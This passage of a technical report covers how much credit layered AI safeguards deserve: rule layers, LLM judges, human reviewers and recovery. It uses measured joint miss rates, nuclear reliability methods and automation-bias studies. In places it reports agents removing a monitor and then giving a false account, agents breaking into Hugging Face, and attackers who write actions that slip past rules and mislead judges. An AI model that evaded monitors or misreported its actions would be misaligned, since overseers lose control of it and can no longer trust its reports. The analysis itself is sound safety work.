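| Rule layer and Opus | 7 (1.3%) | 1.4% | 1.9 |
| Haiku and Opus | 29 (5.2%) | 1.1% | 1.3 |

The rule layer missed 12% of the actions that Opus missed, close to its usual rate. Haiku missed 49% of them, nearly five times its usual rate. Adding Haiku to Opus therefore gains only 0.3 points, while adding the rule layer gains 0.9, even though Haiku is more accurate on its own. In the beta-factor formula, the two judges have a β of a little under a half.

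This can reverse the order in which a company ranks its findings. Suppose it runs the rule layer, Haiku and Opus together, and one of them fails. Yang's counts show what the other two would miss:

| Layer that fails | Layers that remain | Misses if independent | Misses measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | Rule layer and Opus | 8 of 560 | 7 of 560 |
| Opus | Rule layer and Haiku | 8 of 560 | 9 of 560 |
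| Rule layer | Haiku and Opus | 6 of 560 | 29 of 560 |

In Yang's data, losing the rule layer was the most serious of the three losses by a factor of at least three, but a rater who multiplied the layers' separate miss rates would rank it the least serious.

Seven joint misses are too few to estimate a rate precisely. Yang's 95% interval for the joint miss rate of the rule layer and Opus runs from about 0.5% to 2.6%, or 1.6 to 2.3 points of credit. The interval for the two judges runs from about 3.5% to 7.4%, or 1.1 to 1.5 points. The two pairs clearly differ, but the decimals in their credit are only approximate.

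Yang also did not establish that the rule layer and the judges fail independently. Before collecting most of the judges' verdicts, Yang fixed a standard for how close to independence the rule layer and a judge had to be, and none of the four pairs met it. Three of the pairs had too few joint misses to pass even if they were perfectly independent. Yang detected no link between the rule layer's misses and the judges', which is weaker than showing that no link exists.

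### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang summarises each stack by the number of independent layers that would produce its joint miss rate. If P is the joint miss rate and g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates, the number of multiplication-equivalent layers is

n = ln P / ln g

This is the same as dividing the stack's credit by the average credit of its members. For Haiku and Opus, the result is 1.29 / 0.98, or about 1.3. For the rule layer and Opus, it is about 2.1, slightly above two because the pair missed a little less than it would have if the two layers failed independently.

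Two layers that fail together as often as their miss rates allow should count as one, but n equals 1 only if those rates are the same. Suppose one layer misses 50% of harmful actions and another misses 5%, and the first misses everything that the second does. The first layer adds no protection, yet the formula gives an n of 1.6. Yang therefore reports the value under perfect coupling, called the floor, beside every result. When n is 1.6, a floor of 1.6 means that combining the layers has added nothing, while a floor of 1.0 means it has added a fair amount.

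Each of the six pairs of judges was equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.6 independent layers, and each of the four pairs of the rule layer and a judge to between 1.8 and 2.1. All four judges together were equivalent to about 1.8. If a case that a judge refers to a person counts as missed, the four judges together missed 19 harmful actions, while the rule layer with any one judge missed between 7 and 14.

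Using judges from different companies made little difference. Yang added a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek for two of the three groups of test actions, and each pair that included it came to between 1.3 and 1.4 layers. A company that replaces one of its two Claude monitors with a competitor's model should not assume it has gained a full point of credit.

Judges may miss the same actions because those actions are hard for any model to recognise, or because the judges share some more specific weakness. Yang tried to separate the two explanations and could not. Difficulty explained 32% to 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on how Yang measured difficulty and counted misses. Software researchers showed in the 1980s that difficulty alone can make independently written programs fail on the same inputs. A rater can use the joint miss rate without knowing why the judges miss the same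 actions, but the company needs to know why before it can choose a better second layer.

### Why accuracy alone did not predict what a layer added

Companies usually test a gate by itself and report its miss rate. Yang checked whether that rate predicts how much the gate adds to three judges already running. The table counts a case as missed if a layer refers it to a person. It adds up the new catches over the four possible sets of three judges, so one action can count more than once.

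| Added to three judges | Miss rate alone | Harmful actions newly caught |
|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rule layer with extra rules for cloud systems | 11.1% | 86 |
| Fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| Blocklist of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The extra cloud rules cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth but did not improve the stack, because the three judges already caught the same actions. The blocklist missed six in seven harmful actions but caught a few that the three judges had let through. The rule layer and the average fourth judge had nearly the same miss rate, but adding the rule layer improved the stack about four times as much as adding a fourth judge.

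In the earlier formula for the risk increase, R × (1 − m), m therefore has to be the lost layer's miss rate on attempts that get past all the other layers. Its miss rate on harmful attempts in general can be far too high or too low. If the cloud rules had been off for a month while three judges kept working, the estimated risk increase would be zero based on Yang's data, even though the rule layer's own test score would have dropped noticeably.

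This evidence covers one set of extra rules, and nearly all the actions those rules newly caught came from one group of test cases. Yang warns against concluding that extra rules are always redundant. But a single counterexample is enough to show that a company can't infer a layer's contribution from its score when tested alone.

### Unfamiliar actions and the limits of the study

The rule layer's 13.4% miss rate is an average over three groups of actions. The layer missed 6.2% of the first group, which its developers had used to tune it. It missed 6.1% of the second, but the developers had added a rule whenever one of those cases exposed a gap. The third group covered areas the rules did not target, such as cloud credentials, databases and software supply chains, and the layer missed 46 of its 87 harmful actions (52.9%).

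At that rate a layer gets 0.3 points. Together, the rule layer and any one judge still missed only one to three of the 87 actions, but this was mostly due to the judge, which must have caught at least 43 of the 46 actions that the rules missed. A layer can fail independently of another and still be nearly useless, so a rater needs its miss rate for the kind of action in the finding. If the company with the failed monitor wrote its gate's rules for file deletion, the gate's overall score is a poor guide to how well it stops leaks of code.

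The pattern weakened on cases from another team. Yang ran the rule layer and three judges on 558 risky code snippets from the public benchmark RedCode-Exec, counting a mere warning as a miss. The rule layer missed 431 snippets, and each judge missed between 336 and 407. Pairs of the rule layer and a judge were still less coupled than pairs of judges, but they were only about halfway between full coupling and independence, whereas on Yang's own cases they had been close to full independence.

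Yang is the study's only author and also wrote the software that contains the rule layer. All three main groups of actions came from the same project. People or models wrote them as test cases, so none came from the logs of working agents. For the unfamiliar group, an outside annotator checked the labels and Yang dropped the cases where the annotator disagreed, so the remaining actions are clearer than many real ones. Three of the four main judges came from one company, and every judge used the same prompt template.

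Yang has published the verdicts, the analysis scripts and a list of seven conclusions withdrawn after further checks. Yang also repeated the judging with fixed model versions. Sonnet missed 95 harmful actions in the main run and 21 in the repeat, which used an older version of the model, but the gap between the two kinds of pair remained. The contrast between rules and judges is therefore better supported than any individual miss rate. A company could use the contrast as a first assumption, but it should measure its own miss rates.

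### When the probabilities are only assigned

Many proposals for layered AI safety assign a probability to each layer without measuring the layers together. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) do this in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, where they illustrate their design for AI agents with a robot in a care home. One layer checks whether the robot's plan is allowed, another checks whether the surroundings are suitable, and the last controls how the robot moves. They set the probabilities that the layers hold at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, and the probability that any two fail together at 0.02.

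Each of these three layers checks something different, so none can back up another, and all three must work for the robot to be safe. If their failures tend to coincide, fewer runs contain a failure and the robot is safer overall. When layers do back each other up, as in the outage example, coincident failures make the system less safe. A rater who applies the formula for one arrangement to the other will therefore adjust for coincident failures in the wrong direction.

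Bensalem and colleagues call their numbers illustrative and base some of them on tests of other systems. The 0.95, for instance, draws on one tool that recalled 90.1% of the relevant rules and another that prevented every hazard in its robot tests. The 0.02 is an assumption. Two formulas in the worked example are exact expressions for the same probability of safe operation, but they give 0.826 and 0.857 because the probabilities assigned to them are incompatible.

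The contradiction barely weakens the argument for the design, and Bensalem and colleagues present how to estimate these quantities as an open problem. It would matter more in a real rating, because nobody would notice it unless they calculated the answer both ways. Joint counts like Yang's can't contradict each other this way, since they all come from the same set of actions (560 in Yang's case).

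### Training methods that may fail together

Developers also combine methods for training a model to behave well. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask whether one method would still work when another fails. They note that ten independent safeguards that each fail 1 time in 10 would all fail together only once in ten billion times. If the failures were perfectly correlated, all ten would fail together 1 time in 10, and the other nine would add nothing.

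Dung and Mai compare seven methods against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the cheapest methods have almost the same weaknesses. The first trains a model by rewarding answers that people prefer, the second uses another AI's ratings instead, and the third has a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. By their analysis, five conditions could defeat all three: a sudden jump in capability, a model that learns early to fake good behaviour, narrow training that causes misbehaviour elsewhere, tasks whose answers are as hard to check as to produce, and good behaviour that does not carry over to new situations.

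Other combinations of safety techniques have fewer failure conditions in common. In debate, two AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai find that both clearly fail under only one condition, when good behaviour does not generalise. They recommend more research on whether developers can combine the two.

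These results come from argument, and Dung and Mai describe them as exploratory and uncertain. A tick or a cross in their comparison shows whether a method has a non-negligible chance of failing under some condition, but not how large that chance is. Their table and text are also inconsistent in places. For example, they mark iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion in the table, but write in the text that it may be prone to both.

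Raters should count a model's training as one layer at most. A company that used all three cheap methods should not claim three points for trained refusal. The comparison leaves out monitors, safety tests and other controls that work outside training, so it provides no evidence that a sandbox fails whenever training does. Dung and Mai expect such controls to be valuable partly because they work so differently from training.

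### Correlation against an intelligent adversary

Some critics think that figures like these mean little for AI, because an attacker or a capable agent can look for the one action that every layer misses. Such a search can produce joint failures that would almost never happen by chance. On this view, Dung and Mai's comparison and Yang's joint miss rates both borrow their reasoning from fields without an intelligent opponent, such as protecting power plants from storms.

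The critics are right that a low correlation on ordinary cases guarantees nothing under attack. Yang agrees and warns that a company facing an adaptive attacker cannot treat a score near two layers as protection. An attacker who knows the rule layer's patterns can write a harmful action that matches none of them and include text in it that misleads the judge.

The best reply is to measure what an attacker achieves against the whole stack. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, distinguish this from two other measurements that people often confuse with it. The first is whether the same harmful requests can get past each layer when the attacker writes a new prompt for each layer. The second is whether two layers miss the same prompt, which Yang measured for actions. Neither result determines how much gets through when an attacker targets the whole stack.

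Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on small open models. A filter that flags improbable text blocked every prompt with a machine-generated suffix but none of the prompts that an attack composed from fluent sentences. A separate guard model cut the success rate of the fluent attack from 74% to 3%. But an AI attacker that rewrote its own prompts got past the guard 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search effort. The credit a layer deserves under attack therefore depends on who is attacking and how.

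They also attacked complete stacks of safeguards. In every comparison precise enough to tell, more attacks got through than they had estimated by combining separate tests of each safeguard. Multiplying the separate figures would have given those stacks too much credit.

Their study also shows how easily a correlation between safeguards can mislead. They ran the same attack several times with no safeguard present, and the same requests tended to succeed each time, with a correlation of 0.62 between runs. No pair of safeguards was measurably more correlated than that. Much of the apparent overlap between safeguards may therefore come from the requests and the attack. Anyone who reports such a correlation should first compare it with the correlation between runs without safeguards.

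Measuring correlation on ordinary cases is still useful in two ways. First, many initiating events involve no adversary. An engineer who tells an agent to save work in a public folder is not searching for a gap in the monitoring, and Yang's kind of measurement is appropriate for such mistakes. Second, a high correlation also indicates weakness against attacks, because when layers miss the same things by accident, an attacker needs to find only one weakness instead of two. A low correlation is ambiguous under attack, because a determined attacker may still find an action that defeats both layers.

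A rater can therefore use different credits for different sources of initiating events. For staff mistakes, a joint miss rate on realistic cases is enough. For deliberate misuse, planted instructions, or an agent that may be evading its monitors, the credit should be based on the results of an attack on the whole stack. If nobody has carried out such an attack, the rater can count only the strongest layer, which is correct if the attacker can make the other layers fail whenever the strongest one does.

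### Shared causes to check

Many shared causes are visible in a system's design before anyone runs a joint test. The table lists five that are likely to matter in AI systems.

| What the layers share | How they can fail together | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | A monitor and a reviewer built on one model have the same blind spots | Which model and version each layer actually uses |
| Logs | Every monitor that reads the log misses an action that never reaches it | Whether any layer sees actions by another route |
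| Credentials | An agent with an administrator's key widens its own permissions and turns off its monitor | Whether any one key can change two layers |
| Configuration | One wrong entry or faulty update opens both the gate and the permissions | Which files, lists and update tools the layers share |
| Team | The people who wrote the rules also chose the tests, and overlooked the same threats in both | Whether outsiders wrote some of the tests |

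Building layers on different language models makes them only partly independent. Bensalem and colleagues suggest doing this, but they expect some correlation to remain because leading models share much of their training data and all the layers read the same plan. They also suggest basing one layer on something other than a language model. Yang's results support both points, since judges from different companies missed many of the same actions and the rule layer caught most of those.

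A company may also request one model and get a reply from another. In Yang's main run, an older version of Opus handled 50 of 112 batches, and for 36 of those the only sign was a field that recorded which model had replied. If two layers call the same supplier, one such unannounced change can weaken both at once.

Shared software can cause problems even when every part works as designed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one model repeatedly rewrote the instructions of another model that scored code quality. At one point it replaced the scoring instructions with a placeholder, which made the scoring model's replies unreadable, and the surrounding software silently recorded 3 out of 5 for everything. A constant 3 was closer to the human average than the model's original 4s and 5s, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system kept the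 change.

The same fault could disable a safety stack, though that system was not one. If several gates pass their verdicts through one piece of software that treats an unreadable reply as approval, a single formatting change opens all of them. Wahi recommends that a rejection by a mechanical rule always override a model's approval. This keeps the rule useful when the model is wrong, as long as the rule does not depend on the same software.

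Of the causes that can make layers fail together, a shared development team is the hardest to see in a diagram. Yang's rule layer missed about 6% of the actions its developers had used to improve it, but more than half of the actions in areas they had not targeted. If the same people had written the judges' instructions with the same threats in mind, both layers might have been weak in the same places.

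If a company can name the parts its layers share, it can include them in the calculation using Jahanian's method. The analyst lists the system's independent parts, marks which safety functions need each one, and calculates the probability of every combination of working and failed parts. In Jahanian's example of a road tunnel, fire suppression, smoke extraction and evacuation rely on ten subsystems, which have 1,024 possible combinations. An AI company with three layers needs far fewer combinations, and could do the calculation by hand for its logging service, credentials and list of approved addresses.

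Causes that nobody can pinpoint, such as blind spots common to all language models, show up only when layers are tested together. A company that has not run such tests will have to use a figure from elsewhere and say so. Yang's results suggest one point for two model-based judges together. They suggest two points for a judge and a rule layer if the finding concerns actions the rules cover, and one point otherwise. None of these figures applies to an attacker who has studied the layers.

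## How much credit human review and recovery deserve

In the ten-day outage example, the security team reacts too late to 1 alert in 10. That rate is made up, and a company rating a real outage might have to guess it too. People can do two different jobs among the safety layers, and a guess that suits one may be badly wrong for the other.

An approver decides whether an action may run before it starts. A responder learns of trouble after it has started and tries to stop it before the end state. An approver fails by agreeing to something harmful, while a responder can fail by dismissing a real alert or by making the right decision too late. A rater therefore needs a separate miss rate for each job. If the same engineer does both, the two failures are not independent, because someone who has just approved a step is unlikely to raise the alarm about it.

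### The conditions for a recovery point

The NRC's December 2000 procedure allows the recovery point only when five conditions all hold. The right-hand column lists the equivalent conditions for a company that runs AI agents.

| NRC condition | What an AI operations team would need |
|---|---|
| There is enough time | The team can notice, decide and act before the end state |
| Staff can reach the equipment | Someone on duty holds the rights to stop the agent, and the agent cannot withdraw them |
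| Training covers the action | The people on call have practised stopping a running agent |
| Written procedures cover the action | A document explains how to stop the agent and who may order it at night |
| The necessary equipment is ready | The stop switch works, and backups exist of whatever the agent might delete |

A team that meets only four of the conditions gets no credit. The NRC's example of a recoverable fault is a pump whose automatic start has failed. Staff can earn the point if an indicator shows the pump's status and a simple action would start it in time. The dead monitor would not qualify because nothing showed that it was off, so if the agent had begun a leak on the fifth day, nobody would have known to restore the monitor. A dashboard light that turned red whenever the monitor went silent could have alerted staff.

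A badly planned recovery can also make things worse. In April 2013, Unit 1 of the Nine Mile Point nuclear plant lost some of its control power during a refuelling outage. The NRC found that the unit then lost all shutdown cooling because the company's procedures for restoring the power were inadequate. Without cooling, the water would have boiled in less than two hours. Similarly, an AI team that hurriedly restores a crashed monitor from an old backup might bring back outdated rules.

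One point of credit is a starting value. Later NRC guidance lists recovery credit among the cautious assumptions that analysts should correct when they know the first estimate was too pessimistic. An AI company could argue for more than one point in the same way, but it would need evidence from its own team.

### The time test

A responder can prevent the harm only if

t(detect) + t(decide) + t(act) < t(harm)

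where t(harm) is the time from the initiating event to the end state.

Suppose an agent needs 20 seconds to upload a confidential file. The monitor raises an alert after 10 seconds. The engineer on call opens it four minutes later, takes six minutes to understand it, and needs one more minute to cut off the agent's access. The response takes over 11 minutes, more than 30 times too long. Training the engineer to work twice as fast would not help, so the responder gets no credit against this end state. (The times in this section are invented.)

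If every leak takes 20 seconds, the security team is always too late, and the chance of a leak is 0.01 whether the monitor is on or off. The risk increase from the ten-day outage falls from 0.0081 to zero. The outage now looks trivial, but only because the company's baseline risk was about five times the figure in the original calculation. A rater who lowers the credit for human response should therefore report the new baseline as well as the new increase.

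The company could also slow the agent down. If the action gate held every upload to an unfamiliar address for 15 minutes, the same engineer would finish with about four minutes to spare. Reactor operators similarly rely on a standby supply of cooling water during shutdown, which the NRC says "buys time" to stop a leak or restore heat removal. However, the credit for the engineer would then depend on the hold, so a faulty update that removed the hold would take away both layers at once.

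For slow harms, the test depends on how often someone checks. Suppose a user spends three weeks asking a chatbot for help with a weapon and receives serious help on the sixth day. Software scans the logs once a week, and staff need two days to review a flagged account and close it. Even if the scan never misses such a user, it must run within the first four days for staff to act in time. The next scan is equally likely to fall at any time in the coming week, so staff are too late 3 times in 7, and human review earns about 0.4 points. With a daily scan, staff would always be in time.

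The length of the campaign does not matter here, because the time available to act ends when the end state is reached. If the user received serious help in the first hour, neither schedule would work. Closing the account must also end the attempt. If the user can open a new account the same evening, the time needed to act has to include finding the new one.

Average response times can also mislead. A team that typically responds in 20 minutes may need three hours on a holiday, so a rater should ask how often the whole response would take longer than the harm takes to occur.

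### Estimating how often people make mistakes

A responder who has enough time can still misread the alert or stop the wrong process. The NRC's 2000 procedure sorts important operator actions into four categories of error probability. Actions that fail between 5% and 50% of the time get one point. Each further point lowers both limits by a factor of ten, so four points cover 0.005% to 0.05%. The procedure's general matrix allows two points for an operator action, or only one if the operator is under high stress.

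These bands are so wide that a person who fails 4 times in 10 gets the same single point as one who fails 1 time in 10. Treating both as 1 in 10 would understate the first person's failure rate by a factor of four. A company that has measured how often its reviewers fail should use that rate instead of the band.

Human reliability analysis is meant to estimate the probability of human error from the conditions in which a task is done. SPAR-H, a method that Idaho National Laboratory developed for the NRC and published in 2005, splits a task into diagnosis (working out what is wrong) and action (carrying out the response). Each part has a base error rate, which the analyst multiplies by factors for those conditions.

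| Condition | Diagnosis | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Base error rate | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Too little time | Certain failure | Certain failure |
| Barely enough time | × 10 | × 10 |
| Plenty of time | × 0.1 | × 0.1 |
| High stress | × 2 | × 2 |
| Little training or experience | × 10 | × 3 |
| Extensive training and experience | × 0.5 | × 0.5 |

Five more factors cover the task's complexity, the written procedures, the design of the equipment, fitness for duty and the way the organisation works. When three or more conditions are unfavourable, plain multiplication can produce a probability above 1, so SPAR-H uses

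P = b × M / (b × (M − 1) + 1)

where b is the base rate and M is the product of the factors.

Suppose an alert wakes a new engineer at three in the morning, with barely enough time to respond. For diagnosis, M is 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 and P is 0.67. For action, M is 10 × 2 × 3 = 60 and P is 0.06. The two probabilities add up to 0.73, which is worth 0.1 points. An experienced engineer with plenty of time and ordinary stress would fail about 1 time in 1,800 (0.00055), which is worth more than three points.

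The method is more useful for rejecting credit than for granting it. The first result is believable because almost everything about the situation is bad. The second result depends on base rates and factors meant for nuclear plant crews, and nothing shows that they apply to someone reading an agent's log. Even in the nuclear industry, analysts using another common method have interpreted its recovery factors differently, and their error probabilities for similar actions at different plants can differ by orders of magnitude.

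In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026), of the Halden human-factors research project in Norway, asks whether traditional human reliability methods still work when people work with AI, or whether analysts should treat the person and the AI as one system. Bye also doubts that people who have only watched a system for a long time can still step in. Analysts using SPAR-H could treat the resulting loss of skill as weaker training. But SPAR-H has no factor for an AI system that sometimes gives its supervisor a convincing but false account of what it did, as one of OpenAI's agents did after removing its monitor.

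### Automation bias

People tend to check less when an automated system helps them. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) describes two kinds of error that result. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert. In an error of commission, the person follows wrong automated advice even though other evidence contradicts it.

Many of the measurements Stein collects come from medicine. In a randomised study of US clinicians, an accurate AI model raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, but a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased model also explained its answers, accuracy was 9.1 points below the baseline, which was not a statistically significant improvement. In another experiment, researchers deliberately made a system misread heart traces, and the accuracy of the trainee doctors using it fell from 57%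 to 48%. Across several studies, clinicians switched from a correct answer to a wrong one after automated advice in 6% to 11% of cases.

These figures show that a reviewer's accuracy depends on whether the aid is right. A safety rating needs the reviewer's miss rate when the aid is wrong, which can't be read from an average over all cases. None of these figures is a miss rate for someone who reviews an agent's actions, so a rater should not use them as one.

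Suppose a screening model labels 1 in 10 harmful actions "safe", and an approver sees the label next to every action. Without labels, the approver misses 2 harmful actions in 10. With a "safe" label, the approver misses 7 in 10. Multiplying the model's miss rate by the approver's unaided rate gives 2%, while the two together really miss 7%. The gap would be smaller if the approver had to record a decision before seeing the label. (These numbers are invented.)

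Experience reduces the bias but does not remove it. Stein describes pilots who shut down an engine in a simulator because of a false automated alert, after saying they would not. A company will therefore learn more from a drill than from asking its reviewers what they would do. The bias can also grow while a system performs well. A review aid that is right 95% of the time may do the most damage after users have learned that checking is usually a waste of effort.

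Adding a second approver may help much less than a company expects. In experiments Stein cites, teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems the automation had failed to flag. Under SPAR-H, if two people's errors depend strongly on each other and the first person has failed, the second fails with probability (1 + p) / 2, where p is the second person's ordinary error rate. If each approver ordinarily misses 10% of problems, the second misses 55% of what the first missed. Both then miss 5.5% of problems, compared with 1% if their errors were independent, so the second approver adds only about a quarter of a point.

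The clinical results come from people who received advice while making a diagnosis, often in minutes. An engineer who approves a major change to an agent's permissions may have a day to decide. Stein expects slower work to reduce the pressure to make snap judgements but to bring other problems, such as fading skills and reviewers who each assume that somebody else checked.

### What volume does to review

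The agent in the outage example takes 10,000 actions a day, and a person who spent 10 seconds reviewing each would need nearly 28 hours. Companies therefore use software to select which actions a person sees, so the reviewer can catch a harmful action only if the software selects it. The earlier formula for a monitor with partial coverage applies here too. The unwatched share is the share of harmful actions that the software does not select.

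Suppose the software refers 100 actions a day, including 9 in 10 of the harmful ones. The reviewer has five hours, or three minutes per action, and misses 1 in 10. The overall miss rate is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%. A cautious manager then lowers the threshold so that the software refers 1,000 actions a day, including 95 in 100 of the harmful ones. With 18 seconds for each, the reviewer now misses 3 in 10, and the overall miss rate rises to about 34%. The stricter setting has made the system less safe. (These numbers are invented too.)

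Choosing the best threshold requires knowing how quickly a reviewer's accuracy drops as their workload grows. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) studies this problem using 125 actions by coding agents. It finds an inverted-U curve, but the reviewer's fatigue is simulated, and AI models playing different characters stand in for human judges. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper presents the results as a demonstration of a method and proposes fitting the curve to real reviewers next. It gives raters a reason to include limits on attention in their calculations, but not a reliable number to use for those limits.

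He et al. (July 2026) studied 802 software developers in their real work, as their pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) reached 2.09 times the baseline. The share of pull requests merged and the share later reverted both stayed flat. If reviewers had begun to let through many obviously broken changes, reverts should have become more common, so the result is mild evidence against a visible collapse in review.

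Steady merge and revert rates are weak evidence about whether reviewers would catch a harmful change. People revert a change when they notice a problem, and they may never notice a well-hidden security hole. Careful reviewers would produce a flat merge rate if the quality of the proposals had not changed, but so would reviewers who approve most things out of habit. Even if review was as good as before, more than twice as many proposals at the same rates means more than twice as many faulty changes in the code, so a risk rating has to count those changes as well as the rate.

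The share of permission requests that users approve is similarly hard to interpret, because a high approval rate may show only that most requests are harmless. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful. A reviewer who approves everything has an approval rate of 100%, while one who approves every harmless request and refuses 9 in 10 harmful ones has a rate of 99.91%. Over 1,000 requests, the second reviewer would refuse, on average, about one more than the first.

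The approver is often the person who gave the agent its task. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that such users must pursue their own goal while granting permissions, checking the agent's choices and foreseeing the consequences. Developers, meanwhile, largely judge agents by speed, accuracy and throughput. An engineer with a deadline has more reason to approve the next step than a security reviewer in another department does. A rater should record who approves and what else that person is trying to get done.

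### Scoring the cases a model refers to a person

When an AI judge checks an agent's actions, it may answer "review" instead of allowing or blocking. Whether that counts as catching a harmful action depends on what happens next. In Yang's study of action gates, GPT-5.5 answered "review" for 47 of the 560 harmful actions, the three Claude judges for between 2 and 17, and the rule layer for 3. Five conclusions changed depending on whether these cases counted as caught or missed, and each time counting them as caught favoured GPT-5.5.

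| What Yang compared | Referrals count as caught | Referrals count as missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's miss rate | 1.4%, by far the lowest of the judges | 9.8%, close to that of Opus |
| Correlation of its misses with those of other judges | 0.15 to 0.25, the weakest | At least 0.33, similar to the rest |
| Significant wins for a rule layer and judge over two judges | 6 of 12 comparisons | 12 of 12 comparisons |
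| Harmful actions GPT-5.5 adds to the three Claude judges | 21 | 13 |
| Independent layers to which a pair with GPT-5.5 is equivalent | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

A model can improve its score simply by referring more cases. Yang had no human reviewers in the study and could not determine which count was right, so Yang reported the results under both. Yang recommends that anyone evaluating a stack do the same when one of its layers often defers.

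A rater who has an estimate of the human miss rate can do better than either extreme. GPT-5.5 let 8 harmful actions through outright and referred 47. If the person who receives the referrals misses a share h of them, the combined miss rate is

(8 + 47 × h) / 560

This gives 1.4% for a perfect reviewer, 2.3% for one who misses 1 in 10, 5.6% for one who misses half, and 9.8% if nobody stops anything. The layer credit falls from 1.8 points with a perfect reviewer to 1.0 with none, so about 0.8 points of GPT-5.5's apparent credit depend on a human reviewer whose performance was never tested.

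The value of h should be estimated from cases like the ones the model refers to human reviewers. If the model refers cases that are hard for it, they may be hard for people too, and a reviewer's score on typical harmful actions would then overestimate h.

The same calculation works for several layers together. Two of the harmful actions got past both the rule layer and GPT-5.5, and another 8 would be stopped only if a human reviewer caught them. The joint miss rate is therefore between 0.4%, if the reviewer catches all 8, and 1.8%, if the reviewer catches none. If the reviewer misses half, it is 1.1%.

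The credit human review deserves also depends on what the software does when no one answers. If the action waits indefinitely, an unanswered referral blocks it, though this also stops harmless work. If the request expires after an hour and the action then runs, every unanswered referral is a miss. An automatic reply can be almost as bad, since GPT-6 Astra often treated one as permission in AISI's simulated attacks.

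### When a person should get no credit

An approver gets no credit for actions that can run without approval. Turan's own gate has this weakness because it relies on an agent configured to ask for approval. It may work well against honest mistakes, since a cooperative agent will submit its mistaken actions for review. But it gives no protection against an agent that is trying to evade oversight unless the surrounding software blocks the forbidden action until a person approves it.

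Human approval also deserves no credit against harm that the approver cannot see in the request. Turan gives the example of an agent that reads a secret, writes it to a public file and then publishes the file. Someone who approves each step separately may see nothing wrong with any of them. An approver who sees only the agent's own summary may also miss the harm, because an agent that hides its purpose can write a reassuring summary. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* treats a human in the loop as a meaningful safeguard only if that person can independently see what is happening in the loop.

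Responders who depend on a monitor get no separate credit when that monitor is off, as in the ten-day outage. If the monitor was working but less well than usual, they keep credit only for the attempts it still alerted them to.

A human reviewer may deserve less credit against deliberate attackers. Turan notes that other researchers have described attacks that exploit a reviewer's fatigue. An attacker could send hundreds of harmless requests and put the harmful one near the end. A reviewer who earns a point on ordinary traffic may be almost useless by then, so a rating for deliberate misuse needs a miss rate from a test that includes this kind of attack.

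### The case for crediting well-designed review

Giving people no credit because they can fail in so many ways would be simple and cautious, but it would distort the ratings. If an approver stops 9 harmful actions in 10, ignoring this overstates the remaining risk tenfold and can move a finding up a whole grade. A company would then spend effort on the wrong findings and have little reason to keep its reviewers well trained.

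People also have information that the other layers lack. The maintainer who refused the malicious code in AISI's July exercise was outside the system, wasn't relying on the agent to finish a task and was responsible for the project. One refusal doesn't establish a miss rate, but it shows what a person with independent knowledge can add. Human reviewers may have different blind spots from AI judges, which would make them a better second layer than another model. A company would have to test this by having both review the same set of harmful actions.

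To reduce automation bias in such a review, Stein recommends independent checks, access to the underlying evidence and regular practice at reviewing without AI. In one line of experiments, people made fewer errors of both kinds when they felt personally accountable, but just following a procedure did not have the same effect. Written reasons also help if reviewers don't copy them from the AI's output.

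Reviewers also need to see some failures. Aviation training works better when it exposes pilots to deliberate automation failures instead of only warning them that failures happen. Bye suggests what he calls a wild idea, that an AI system could give operators good and bad advice at random to keep them alert. A safer version for agents would be to mix harmless imitations of dangerous requests into an approver's queue. This gives the approver a reason to read each request, and the share of imitations the approver lets through is a direct estimate of the miss rate.

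Suppose a company blocks any change an AI agent requests to its own permissions until a security engineer from another team signs it. Five such requests arrive on a typical day. The engineer reads the actual change and writes a reason for the decision before seeing the AI judge's opinion. Over several months, the company slips in 40 fake requests that should be rejected, and the engineers approve 4 of them. That result supports one point of credit for this kind of request, but not for the thousands of routine actions the engineers never see. A second signature would earn a second point only if the second engineer caught nearly all the fake requests that the first had approved.

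## What test and operating data can show about a layer

The engineers who approved 4 of 40 fake requests have a measured miss rate of 10%, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be from 2.8% to 23.7%. That range corresponds to a layer credit of between 0.6 and 1.6 points. More tests would narrow the range, provided they resemble the attempts the layer will face.

### The records a rater needs

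Operating logs can show how long a monitor was down and how quickly people answered its alerts. They show much less about misses, because a harmful action that nobody noticed looks like any other entry. More traffic doesn't solve this, since a monitor can correctly ignore a million harmless actions and still miss a harmful one. Miss rates therefore usually have to come from tests in which someone knows beforehand which cases are harmful.

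| Record | What a rater uses it for |
|---|---|
| Demands: harmful attempts, real or planted, that reached the layer | The number to divide the misses by |
| Misses, and how each came to light | The miss rate, and a sense of how many misses remain hidden |
| Hours or traffic out of service | The exposure, and the layer's average downtime |
| Time to detection | Whether anyone knew before the end state |
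| Time to response | Whether anyone acted before the end state |
| Version of every component, including models, instructions and rules | Which old results still apply |
| Cause of each failure | Whether the same cause could defeat another layer |

Detection and response need separate entries in the log. According to Raftari's chronology of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's monitoring detected agents scanning for open network ports on 27 June, but the evaluation continued. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 10 and 13 July, and OpenAI did not link the attack to its own agents until 20 July. In a log with only a "detected" field, the port scan would count as a success for the monitoring.

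### How many tests a miss rate needs

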